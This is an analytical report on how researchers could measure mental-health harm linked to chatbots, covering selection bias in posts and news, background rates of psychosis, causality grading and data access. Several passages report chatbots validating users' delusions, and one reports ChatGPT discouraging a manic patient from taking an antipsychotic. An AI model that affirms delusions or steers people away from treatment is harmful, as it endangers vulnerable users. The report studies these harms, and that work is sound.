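- Effect on functioning: what has happened to the patient's sleep, work and relationships.

Their sample note is far more informative than "uses ChatGPT". It describes a patient who talks to the chatbot for one to two hours a day, feels understood by it, still values other people's company and has noticed no change in important beliefs. But the note doesn't give the dates when the patient started using the chatbot or when any symptoms began. Researchers would need both to apply a case definition like the graded one proposed earlier.

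Hudon and colleagues designed AWARE to teach interviewing, not to count cases. They say it isn't a screening tool, and nobody has validated it. They also want clinicians to decide how much to ask each patient. This makes sense in a busy clinic, but it would recreate the problem with the current notes, since clinicians would ask the most questions when they already suspected harm. A count would require everyone to answer the same few questions, including people who seem to have no problem with AI. Clinicians could then use the longer interview with anyone whose answers worried them.

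A hospital could estimate how many cases are missing from its notes by putting the fixed questions to a random sample of 10,000 patients and following up any worrying answers. Suppose the sample's existing notes contain seven cases, as they would at the Danish rate, and interviewers find these seven and another 28. The notes would then contain one case in five, and applying that share to the Danish records would turn 38 patients into about 190. The true multiplier could be quite different, but a hospital could measure it within a year. It would also learn how many of its patients used chatbots without coming to harm.

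The number of recorded cases would probably jump when clinics began asking routine questions, even if nothing had changed for patients. Hospitals would have to record the date each clinic started and treat the following months as a new baseline.

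## How people who post about harm differ from people who are harmed

A hospital can find out how many cases its notes leave out by questioning its patients, but researchers who collect public posts have no list of people to question. People who hold the five views disagree about whether these researchers can still measure the gap between posts and cases. Those who use reports only to raise an alarm doubt that they can. Those who work out rough rates think a guess is good enough if the analyst states it, and those who follow trends only need the gap to stay the same.

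### From a harmed person to a countable post

A harmed person appears in a researcher's count only if someone recognizes the harm, connects it with the chatbot and writes about it in public. The post then has to stay online, and the researcher has to find it and classify it correctly.

The table follows 100,000 harmed people through these steps. All the probabilities are invented, and each applies only to people who passed the previous step. The last column shows how many harmed people 300 posts would represent if one probability varied across its range and the other five stayed the same.

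| Step | Chance | People remaining | Range for the chance | Harmed people per 300 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone recognizes the harm | 50% | 50,000 | 20–80% | 62,500–250,000 |
| Someone connects it with the chatbot | 50% | 25,000 | 30–90% | 56,000–167,000 |
| Someone writes about it in public | 4% | 1,000 | 1–20% | 20,000–400,000 |
| The post stays online | 80% | 800 | 70–90% | 89,000–114,000 |
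| The researcher finds it | 50% | 400 | 30–90% | 56,000–167,000 |
| The researcher classifies it correctly | 75% | 300 | 60–90% | 83,000–125,000 |

The chance of passing all six steps is 0.3%, so 300 posts represent 100,000 people. The writing step affects this estimate most, because the highest estimate in its row is 20 times the lowest. If all six probabilities vary at once, the estimate could be anywhere from about 2,900 to 4 million people.

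Better software can't remove most of the uncertainty, which comes from what people do before there is a post to find. Even if a researcher knew the last three probabilities exactly, the range would still run from about 7,000 to 1.7 million people.

### What relatives notice and users don't

The chance of posting also differs from person to person, so the people who post aren't representative of the people who are harmed. The best evidence comes from the King's College study by Morrin and colleagues, who compared the 95 first-hand accounts with the 90 second-hand ones.

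| Feature of the account | First-hand | Second-hand | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% | +25.6 |
| Symptoms continuing | 6.3% | 26.7% | +20.4 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% | −16.7 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

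A person who has lost insight doesn't recognize that their beliefs are symptoms of an illness. Someone who is certain that a chatbot has revealed a great truth to them sees no harm to report. Morrin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason loss of insight was more common in the second-hand accounts. All eight accounts of recovery came from users themselves, which fits the idea that people write once they can see what happened to them.

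The gap in isolation is the largest, but part of it probably comes from the web form. Relatives had to say whether the person had withdrawn from others, whereas users could only tick "Isolation" in a list of harms or mention it in their own words. Neither version of the form asked about insight, so the gap in insight is better evidence of a real difference. Relatives may also have written mainly about the most conspicuous cases, as Morrin and colleagues point out. However, hospital admissions were about equally common in both groups, so the cases relatives reported were probably not much more severe overall.

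A collection of first-hand posts can greatly understate how many people lose insight, because those who have lost it may be less likely to post. Suppose that 2,000 people have AI-associated delusions and half of them have lost insight. If 5% of those with insight post about the harm, but only 0.5% of those without it do, there will be 50 posts from people with insight and five from people without it. A researcher who relied on these posts would conclude that about one person in 11 had lost insight, when the true share is one in two.

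Relatives' accounts cover some of the people who don't post about their own harm, but someone who has lost insight and cut off their family may appear in neither kind of account. Relatives also miss things that happen in the conversation. They rarely reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm, probably because most had not read the chats.

### How the search shapes the sample

Researchers who study Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, usually begin by choosing which forums to read, and this choice can largely determine what they find. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a forum for people with AI partners. Many users reported that the relationship had improved their lives, and few reported harm. A researcher who read only a forum for people trying to quit chatbots would get the opposite impression.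 The posts in both forums could be honest, because someone who comes to regret an AI relationship has little reason to keep posting among people who celebrate theirs.

*Identifying Topics Related to AI Chatbot Addiction on Social Media* (Kasson, 2026), a university course project, directly compared chatbot forums with recovery forums. Kasson collected 365 posts by searching Reddit for "AI Chatbot Addiction", searching two very large chatbot forums for "addiction", and taking the top posts from two small recovery forums. Symptoms or struggles appeared in 90% of the posts, which is unsurprising given the search terms.

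Among the 237 first-hand posts, posts in the recovery forums more often mentioned distress at being unable to use the chatbot, a wish to quit, and entertainment as the reason for use. People in the general forums more often used chatbots for practical tasks or as a kind of therapy. The comparison is good evidence that the two types of forum attract different people or different stories, although a single person coded all the posts. It can't measure what share of dependent users want to quit, because people join a recovery forum after recognizing the problem and blaming the chatbot for it.

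Kasson's project also shows how a classification can miss a harm. Damage to sleep and physical health came up mostly in the recovery forums, but Kasson read those posts after settling on the list of themes, so no theme covered it. A program that grouped posts by vocabulary identified this harm.

The 334 Reddit entries on chatbot addiction went through a longer series of filters. Shen and colleagues used Google to find forums where people discussed the subject and ended up with 14. They left out deleted posts and posts from deleted accounts. A program then ranked the posts in each forum by how close their meaning was to a query such as "addiction", and the team took the top 100. They read these posts, discarded the irrelevant ones, and added as many as three of the most popular comments on each remaining post. This gave 794 entries, of which 334 were people's accounts of their own addiction.

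These entries are useful for learning what forms addiction takes and how users describe it. They don't show which form is most common, even though 125 entries fitted escapist role-play, 86 artificial companionship and only 13 "epistemic rabbit holes". Forums about role-play may be busier, and someone who asks a chatbot endless questions may not think of that as an addiction. The total doesn't show how common addiction is either, because with a limit of 100 posts per forum, it would have changed little if the number of posts about addiction had doubled.

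*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) combined posts from a recovery forum, r/ChatbotAddiction, with posts from r/AIDangers, where people mostly discuss the risks of AI in general. It reports a dataset of 2,428 posts, but the counts in its table of themes add up to only 1,185. Of these, 457 (38.6%) concerned difficulties with self-control, including addiction, relapse and coping. Others were about human extinction, lost jobs, deepfakes or government policy, and 99 were about running the forums and sharing resources.

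Zhu and colleagues report that self-control was the most common concern. That finding describes their mix of posts from two forums, and adding more posts from r/AIDangers would probably have lowered self-control's share. Their results can't be extended to chatbot users in general, and citing the 2,428 posts as reports of harm would count many people who were only worried about the future.

The largest collection comes from Drexel University in Philadelphia. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, started with every available post in 47 mental-health forums from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2025:

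| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| All posts collected | 4,703,056 |
| After removing deleted, duplicate and very short posts | 3,530,486 |
| Containing at least one of 146 AI-related keywords | 572,734 |
| About using AI for therapy or emotional support, according to a language model | 6,206 |
| After removing advertisements and irrelevant posts | 5,126 |

The 5,126 posts are 0.11% of the original collection, but this is a share of posts, not of people with mental illness who use AI. In 1,521 of them, the writer asked for advice or other people's experiences. A risk or limitation was mentioned in 51% of the posts, but that includes worries about privacy and wrong answers as well as actual injuries.

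The collection is a good source on how English-speaking members of mental-health forums talk about AI support. It would not include a man who developed a delusion while working on a physics theory with ChatGPT and never thought of himself as ill. Aghakhani and Rezapour warn against treating the posts as evidence of benefit or harm "at the individual or population level".

### Who gets into the news

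Journalists are even more selective about cases than forum members are. Most of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed were about deaths. Among articles that gave both the person's age and the outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. These are counts of articles, so a person covered in several articles would be counted more than once.

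Lawsuits help explain the pattern. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A court case gives a reporter a named family, a written complaint and often the chat logs, and families are most likely to sue after a death. The reviewers' search also contributed, because they ran extra queries for "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide" but none for dependence, divorce or lost jobs.

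The articles often lack medical facts. Of the 61 articles with information on evidence, only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. In 38 of the 71 articles, the journalist didn't report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only 12 explicitly described one. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, 16 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had been in a psychiatric hospital before, according to Bergson and colleagues. Patients in psychiatric care have more psychiatric history than other people, and the articles were mostly about suicide rather than psychosis. Still, readers who assume there was no mental illness when an article doesn't mention it would probably misjudge who is at risk.

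The reviewers found 36 separate cases reported in newspapers, but these cases don't show that most people harmed by chatbots die, or that teenagers are at greater risk than adults.

### Publicity

Publicity affects several steps at once. After reading about a case, a wife may recognize that her husband is ill, suspect his chatbot and decide to post her own story. If coverage raised each of the first three probabilities in the table by half, the number of posts would rise from 300 to about 1,010, even if the number of cases stayed the same. People also learn the phrase "AI psychosis" from coverage, and posts that use it are easier to find with a keyword search.

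All the articles in the news review appeared between September 16, 2025, and January 19, 2026, although Chung and colleagues searched for articles published from November 2022 onward. Coverage intensified in those months, but the team read only the first 100 results of each search, and Google News may have ranked recent stories higher. Newspapers had already reported on a teenager's suicide after heavy use of Character.AI in 2024, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues note. A chart of these articles by date would therefore show a sudden rise that is at least partly a result of the search method.

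### Duplicates, false posts and language

One person can appear many times in a collection of reports. A user may post in three forums, his sister may fill in a support group's form, and a reporter may then interview them both. Software can easily remove identical texts, but it has more trouble recognizing when two people have described the same person's illness.

Researchers also reuse published cases. In August 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the 56-year-old man who called ChatGPT "Bobby". By October, Augustin (2025) had retold his story for German-speaking psychiatrists in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*. *The Psychogenic Machine* cites a collection of 17 possible cases from the press that no clinician had validated, and Tong and colleagues drew on press accounts, court documents and an earlier compilation of cases. Someone who counted publications instead of people could easily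 count the same man several times.

The OECD's news monitor lists a study, the Danish search of psychiatric records, as an AI "incident" under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. According to an automatically written explanation on the page, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers concluded only that chatbot use may have contributed to symptoms in 38 patients. It would be wrong to count the entry as one case, or to count the 54,000 patients in its summary, nearly all of whom had no recorded harm.

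Some people post invented stories to get attention, damage a company or promote a rival product. Aghakhani and Rezapour removed advertisements, including posts by developers, but that would not catch a developer who posed as a satisfied or injured user. Nobody seems to have measured how common invented accounts of chatbot harm are.

Signs that a language model wrote a post don't show whether the account is true. A current model can produce a moving account of a breakdown in seconds, but people who rely on a chatbot for everything may also ask it to write down what really happened to them. If researchers discarded every post that looked machine-written, they might exclude some of the most dependent users along with the invented accounts.

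Most collections also favor English and the United States. Aghakhani and Rezapour used only English posts, and Chung and colleagues kept only articles in English or French. Of the 71 articles, 51 (72%) described a case in the United States, which had about 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users by the estimate that Mengesha and colleagues used. In the King's College study, 68.6% of respondents were from North America. Augustin had to rely on American press reports, even though about 39% of people in a German survey used AI. The lack of German cases in Augustin's article is therefore poor evidence that Germans are safer.

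### What the remedies repair

Weighting corrects for groups that post more or less often than others. Suppose researchers have 90 posts from harmed adults and ten from harmed teenagers, and know that 1% of harmed adults post but only 0.1% of harmed teenagers do. The posts then represent 9,000 adults and 10,000 teenagers, so teenagers make up more than half of the cases instead of a tenth. Researchers can't get these two rates from the posts themselves, so they need another source. They also need to know which posters are teenagers, but most Reddit users are anonymous. Weighting can't correct for a group that never posts.

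A survey of randomly chosen chatbot users could estimate the chance that a harmed person posts about it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users had lost sleep or stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot, and ten of those 500 had written about it in public. The estimated chance of posting would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 4%. The highest and lowest values for this step in the table at the start differ by a factor of 20, and this survey would reduce that to about four. The interviewers would have to ask about sleep and friends before they asked about chatbots. If they only asked, "Has a chatbot harmed you?", they would miss people who had not recognized the harm or its possible connection with the chatbot.

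A survey that asks people about posting works for common harms such as dependence. Psychosis is too rare for that, so researchers would have to ask about posting when they interview patients whom doctors have already identified.

Researchers can also use only posts from before a period of heavy publicity. This keeps the chances that people will recognize a harm, connect it to a chatbot and write about it more stable, which helps when comparing periods, but researchers still won't know how high those chances are. Shen and colleagues' collection ended in April 2025, before the months of intense coverage in the news review but after the widely reported suicide in 2024. An earlier cutoff would have avoided that publicity too, but left fewer posts, all of them about older chatbots.

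The search step is the easiest to check. Aghakhani and Rezapour found 6,206 relevant posts among about 3.5 million, or 176 per 100,000. They could draw a random sample of 100,000 posts and have a language model read every one, with no keyword filter. If the model found about 350 relevant posts, and people confirmed them, the original search would have missed about half. Researchers could measure how many posts disappear by saving new ones every day, where the platform allows it, and checking how many are gone a year later.

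Follow-up interviews can correct mistakes in how posts were classified. An interviewer can ask when the symptoms began, request medical records and find out whether two posts concern the same person. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined an analysis of social media with interviews, which helped the researchers interpret changes in what people wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used the conversations themselves, but from only 19 people.

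The main difficulty is that many people won't reply. Suppose researchers write to the people who wrote 300 posts, 60 answer, and 45 of those 60 (75%) turn out to be real cases. Among all 300, the number of real cases could be anywhere from 45, if everyone who didn't answer made up their story, to 285, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who made up their stories have an obvious reason not to answer, and so do people who are still ill.

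If researchers start with first-hand posts, none of these remedies will help them find people who no longer recognize that they are unwell. Relatives can report some of these cases, but finding the rest requires examining people who have not complained.

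## Separating harm caused by a chatbot from coincidence

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so many of them must develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to it, and some of those will talk to it about their delusions. The second major point of dispute is how many of the counted cases are coincidences of this kind. People who use reports only to warn of a possible harm can leave the question to follow-up studies. But anyone estimating a rate of harm from surveys, company records or patient notes has to subtract the cases that would have happened anyway.

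### How many cases to expect by chance

Vaccine-safety researchers have the same problem whenever millions of people get a vaccine in a short time. Wang, Wu and colleagues calculated in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (2013) that about eight in 10 million vaccinated people would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks even if the vaccine were harmless.

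Observed-versus-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with this kind of estimate. It depends on the background rate, which is how often the condition would occur without the exposure:

expected cases = background rate × people exposed × years at risk

observed-to-expected ratio = observed cases ÷ expected cases

*Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany* classes the number of reports as significantly higher than expected if the 95% range for the ratio of observed to expected reports is entirely above 1. Regulators then investigate further.

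For psychosis, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined 44 estimates and arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Applied to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, this gives:

(26.6 ÷ 100,000) × 1.2 billion ≈ 319,000 new cases a year

That is about 6,000 a week. This estimate is slightly too high for 2026 as a whole, because OpenAI announced only in July that it had passed 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). An average of 1.05 billion users would give about 280,000 cases.

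The table shows how the result changes with the background rate.

| Background rate | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate, ages 18–64 | 26.6 | 319,000 |
| 95% range of that estimate | 22.0–31.7 | 264,000–380,000 |
| Ages 18–24, in a six-country study | 44.2 | 530,000 |
| Ages 60–64, in the same study | 5.5 | 66,000 |
| Lowest local rate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 76,000 |
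| Highest local rate (a US study) | 90.0 | 1,080,000 |

The expected number would be higher if ChatGPT's users are younger than the adults in these studies, but only by about two-thirds even if every user were 18 to 24. Where users live could make a larger difference. Of the 177 studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed, 79% were European, 6% Asian and 1% African, so the rate for most of the world's users is uncertain.

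Some of the variation comes from how researchers find cases. For psychotic disorders other than those linked to depression or mania, studies that used population registers found 90.9 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while studies that counted people when they first contacted a service found 17.4. Analysts therefore have to count observed cases in the same way as the cases used to estimate the expected number, or the ratio of observed to expected cases will mostly reflect the difference in method.

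Public reports can't provide the observed number. The Human Line Project's form collected 102 accounts of delusions in six months, while chance alone would have produced more than 100,000 new cases of psychosis among ChatGPT's users in that time. Taken literally, the ratio would mean that ChatGPT prevents nearly all psychosis. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) write in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* that vaccine makers allow for missing reports by repeating the calculation as if people had reported only 50% or 25% of cases. The share of cases reported is clearly far lower for chatbots.

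OpenAI's figures err in the other direction. The company estimates that 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, over 100 times the roughly 4,000 new cases expected weekly among 800 million users. But its estimate includes people who have been ill for years, as well as false alarms.

Even perfect data might not reveal a small effect. If chatbots caused psychosis in one additional user per 100,000 each year, the rate would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, a ratio of 1.04. That would be 12,000 more people a year, but the increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the background rate. Counting only people whose delusions appear in their chats wouldn't solve this problem. If one in 20 of the 319,000 users who would have become psychotic anyway discussed their delusions with ChatGPT, there would be about 16,000 such cases even if the chatbot harmed no one.

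Experience with vaccines also suggests caution about comparing rates before and after an exposure. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for 93 conditions that vaccines don't plausibly cause. Depending on the vaccine and database, the method wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of them as possible side effects. After adjustment for age and sex, it still flagged at least 40% in 12 of 13 analyses.

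Serradell and colleagues, who work for vaccine manufacturers, report that the method uncovered no new safety problems with COVID-19 vaccines. It was more useful for investigating problems that doctors had already noticed. The overall ratio for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was not raised at first, but separate ratios by age and sex showed an excess in young men. Similarly, data on all chatbot users could hide a risk that is obvious in a smaller group, such as young people who have just begun to use a chatbot all night.

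### Grading a single case

The number of cases expected by coincidence can't show which patients a chatbot harmed. To judge whether a drug harmed a particular patient, drug-safety staff use tools such as the Naranjo scale. *You're Not Crazy* contains enough detail to try the scale on the case of the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother.

A woman started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". Over another sleepless night, ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors paused her stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and the delusions disappeared.

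After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother.

The table translates the scale's ten questions and scores her case twice, once skeptically and once generously.

| Question about a drug | Equivalent for a chatbot | Skeptical | Generous |
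|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | Have detailed reports shown that chatbots cause psychosis? | 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Do the logs show use before the first symptom? | 0 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | Did symptoms fade without the chatbot? | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on restarting? | Did symptoms return when use resumed? | 0 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Could sleep loss, drugs or another illness explain it? | −1 | 0 |
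| Did a placebo bring it back? | Did a program that doesn't converse bring it back? | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | Did use exceed an amount known to be harmful? | 0 | 0 |
| Did it change with the dose? | Did symptoms grow with hours of use? | 0 | +1 |
| Had a similar drug done this before? | Had an earlier chatbot done this before? | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence? | Did a clinician observe the symptoms? | +1 | +1 |
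| **Total** | | **0 (doubtful)** | **7 (probable)** |

The two readings differ first on timing, because a skeptic can argue that the idea of a brother she was "supposed to find" was already a symptom when she typed it. When she stopped and restarted using the chatbot, her sleep, stimulant and antipsychotic also changed, so nobody can tell which of these changes mattered. By the second episode she was also using a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that these later delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the coincidence reading.

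The question about other causes is also hard to answer, because sleep loss could be either a risk factor or an alternative cause. Under instructions published by LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, a risk factor is not an alternative cause. Pierre and colleagues think the patient may have had a manic psychosis fueled by lack of sleep, which makes sleep loss look more like a cause. The most reasonable score is probably 2 (two points for timing, one for the doctors' observations, and minus one for other causes), which makes the chatbot a "possible" cause. A psychiatrist who was not involved in the case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

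The conversation itself is the best evidence in this case, but none of the ten questions covers it. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had helped her delusions to form, rather than merely being the subject of them, as a television can be. A scale for chatbots should record whether the chatbot introduced, endorsed or challenged the belief, and when.

Any new scale would need testing, since raters don't always agree even on the existing one. LiverTox cites a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 when the scale's creators rated 63 cases, but only 0.17 when two reviewers rated 225 suspected liver injuries. Psychiatric cases may be even harder to rate. Lopez and colleagues' software classifies all psychiatric disorders as symptoms that patients report, not as objective signs, so it would not support giving even the point for the doctors' observations.

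### New illness, worse illness or new content

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described the woman's case, sets out three possible links between chatbots and psychosis in an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may bring on illness sooner, or make it more severe, in people who would have become ill anyway.

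If a chatbot triggers a psychosis that would never otherwise have occurred, the patient counts toward the incidence of AI-associated psychosis as one case more than expected by chance. If it brings forward a psychosis that would have started a year later, it raises this year's incidence and lowers next year's. The number of people who ever become ill stays the same, so a researcher would have to count the year of health the patient lost instead.

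If a chatbot worsens an existing illness, it adds relapses, hospital days or time spent ill, but no new patients. To count the extra relapses, for example, researchers need to know how often such patients would have relapsed anyway. Serradell and colleagues found that vaccine researchers largely lacked background rates for the worsening of existing illnesses. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because in most of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms.

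If a chatbot only supplies the content of a delusion, the patient would have had delusions about something else without it. Such a case does not add to the excess over the number of cases expected without chatbots, and it belongs in a study of the content of delusions.

One patient can fit more than one description. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and his doctors consider the drugs the more likely cause. ChatGPT told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed". It also discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department. ChatGPT probably didn't start his illness, but it supplied some of the content of his delusions and may have delayed his treatment. His case would count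 as one the chatbot worsened if a delay prolonged his illness.

Short reports rarely allow such distinctions. Morrin and colleagues suspected a new illness in 44.9% of the Human Line Project's accounts and a worsening in 11.4%. But the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 55% of first-hand accounts but only 9% of second-hand ones, so some of the illnesses that looked new had probably begun earlier.

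### Did GPT-4o cause a wave of cases?

The timing of cases is the main evidence from patients and users that one model did unusual damage. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, though they say their design can't establish causation. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so at a constant rate about 16 cases would have fallen in those months. At that rate, 24 or more would occur by chance only about once in 800 times.

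But chatbot use was growing quickly. Interpolation between the published figures for weekly users suggests that 85% to 90% of all ChatGPT use during the study period came after the release. If cases had risen in proportion to use, 24 or 25 of the 28 would have come after the release, almost exactly the number that did. This assumes that use among Vanderbilt's patients grew at about the same pace as use worldwide. Clinicians were also hearing more about "AI psychosis", which would further raise the number of later cases.

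Not all 28 cases involved GPT-4o. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15, and the last eight months of the study came after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.

The Human Line Project's cluster of onsets between April and September 2025 has a similar explanation. The project's form collected reports from August 2025 to early February 2026, and the median length of symptoms was four months. If people typically filled in the form about four months after their problems began, most onsets would fall between April and early October 2025 regardless of how the model behaved. Length of symptoms is only a rough guide to that delay, but the match is close enough that the cluster is weak evidence that GPT-4o caused the problems.

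GPT-4o's poor results in Transluce's simulated conversations are better evidence, and they make it plausible that the model affected real users. But Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did about as badly, so the problem may have been common to that generation of chatbots.

The dates add little evidence against GPT-4o unless researchers can compare them with usage figures. The Vanderbilt team could help by publishing monthly case counts and the dates for its 17 patients with neutral chatbot use. If harmful cases per user fell after August 2025 while neutral ones didn't, the evidence for a model effect would be much stronger.

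### Studies that could settle the matter

In a cohort study, researchers would record people's health and chatbot use before anyone became ill, then compare heavy users with similar light users. They would use usage logs to check whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. Such a study would have to be very large. If a tenth of participants were heavy users and heavy use doubled the risk, researchers would need about 180 new cases for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which means following roughly 600,000 people for a year. A study of relapses among people who already have a psychotic illness could be much smaller, but it would not show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

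A case-crossover study needs no separate control group, because each patient serves as their own comparison. Researchers compare a patient's chatbot use in the week before the illness began with their use in an earlier week. Suppose that among 100 patients, 30 used a chatbot heavily only in the week before onset and ten only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. Genes, upbringing and medical history can't explain the difference, since they are the same in both weeks.

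Early symptoms of illness can explain a rise in chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may do more of everything at night, like Sarma's patient with the showers. Researchers could check whether video streaming or web searches rose just as much, and whether chatbot use rose before the first sign of illness.

Model changes can serve as natural experiments, because a company can replace a model for millions of people on the same day. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for psychosis before and after the change, both among users of that chatbot and among users of one that didn't change. If admissions fell from 30 to 27 per 100,000 in the first group and stayed at 30 in the second, the change probably prevented about three admissions per 100,000 users. The result would be more convincing if the company introduced the new model in different regions at different times.

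Randomized experiments would give the clearest answer, but no ethics committee would let researchers try to make people psychotic. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as more or less sycophancy. Researchers could measure how convinced participants become, whether they still consider counterevidence, and how they sleep that night. These are possible steps toward a delusion, so the experiments would test the mechanism but would not show how often people become ill. The paper also calls for clinicians to report suspected episodes as they occur and for patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records.

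The Vanderbilt and King's College London studies could not establish causation, because they used existing notes and reports. UCSF and Stanford University planned to begin a more direct study in 2026. The researchers intend to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, and to look for markers that predict a crisis. This could show whether heavy use tends to come before or after symptoms. Because the study covers only people with mental illness, it can't show how many equally heavy users stay well.

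## Who can get the data

To learn how many heavy users stay well, researchers would need conversation records that only the companies hold. The third major disagreement is over whether outsiders can check the companies' figures or produce their own. Researchers who would count harms in conversations need those records, while those who collect public reports need only posts, but companies control access to both.

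### Public posts

Until 2023, researchers could download large numbers of posts from Reddit and Twitter cheaply or for free. That year Reddit began charging heavy users of its data interface and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers relied on. Twitter, now X, ended free research access. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) points out that platforms often have little incentive to share data, especially when the findings may make them look bad.

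Access in late 2026 depends on the platform:

- Reddit is the main source of posts about chatbot harm. At its 2023 price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, with up to 100 posts per request, the 4.7 million posts in the Drexel collection would have cost about $11. The bigger obstacles are that Reddit decides who may use the data and that its interface returns no more than about 1,000 posts from any one list.
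- X charged $5,000 a month for up to a million posts in 2023. Researchers now get free access only in cases covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the research group Democracy Reporting International access to public posts without a quota, as described by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The order covered research on the Hungarian elections and ran only until June 30.
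- Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library. Researchers who use the library's programming interface can export only aggregated results, according to Democracy Reporting International (2025).
- TikTok requires researchers to apply. Those from civil society groups have to work in a "clean room", where TikTok audits every script they run and releases only aggregated results.
- Discord has no general research interface. Most conversations take place in separate communities called servers, and a researcher needs the administrators' permission to install a program that reads a server's messages.

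Reddit and X also require people who use their interfaces to remove posts that the writers have deleted. This respects the writers' wishes, but it means another team can't check the original count.

### What missing posts do to an estimate

With a random sample, researchers can estimate the total number of posts:

estimated total = matching posts in the sample ÷ share of all posts in the sample

Suppose a 1% random sample of a year's posts contains 40 first-hand accounts of harm. The estimated total is 4,000, with a 95% range of about 2,800 to 5,200. If a search tool instead returns the 40 posts it ranks as most relevant, the researcher doesn't know what share of the accounts these are, so the total could be 40 or 40,000.

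Deleted posts make the count too low and can also create a false trend. Suppose people post 1,000 accounts of harm in 2024 and 1,000 in 2026. If 5% of posts disappear within a few months and 30% within two years, a researcher who collects them at the end of 2026 will find 700 from 2024 and 950 from 2026, an apparent rise of 36%.

Tech Policy Press reports that between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and that the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Posts about suicide may also disappear more often than most, since platforms restrict them. If 40% of them disappeared but only 20% of other posts did, their share would fall from 1% of all posts to 0.75% of those remaining.

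### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Article 40 requires these companies to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company. They can work for a nonprofit, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

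The company decides whether researchers qualify. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a summary of a July 2026 article, gives figures from a German project that tracks applications. Companies had approved 20 of 46 applications and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. The true rejection rate is probably higher, because researchers report their results voluntarily.

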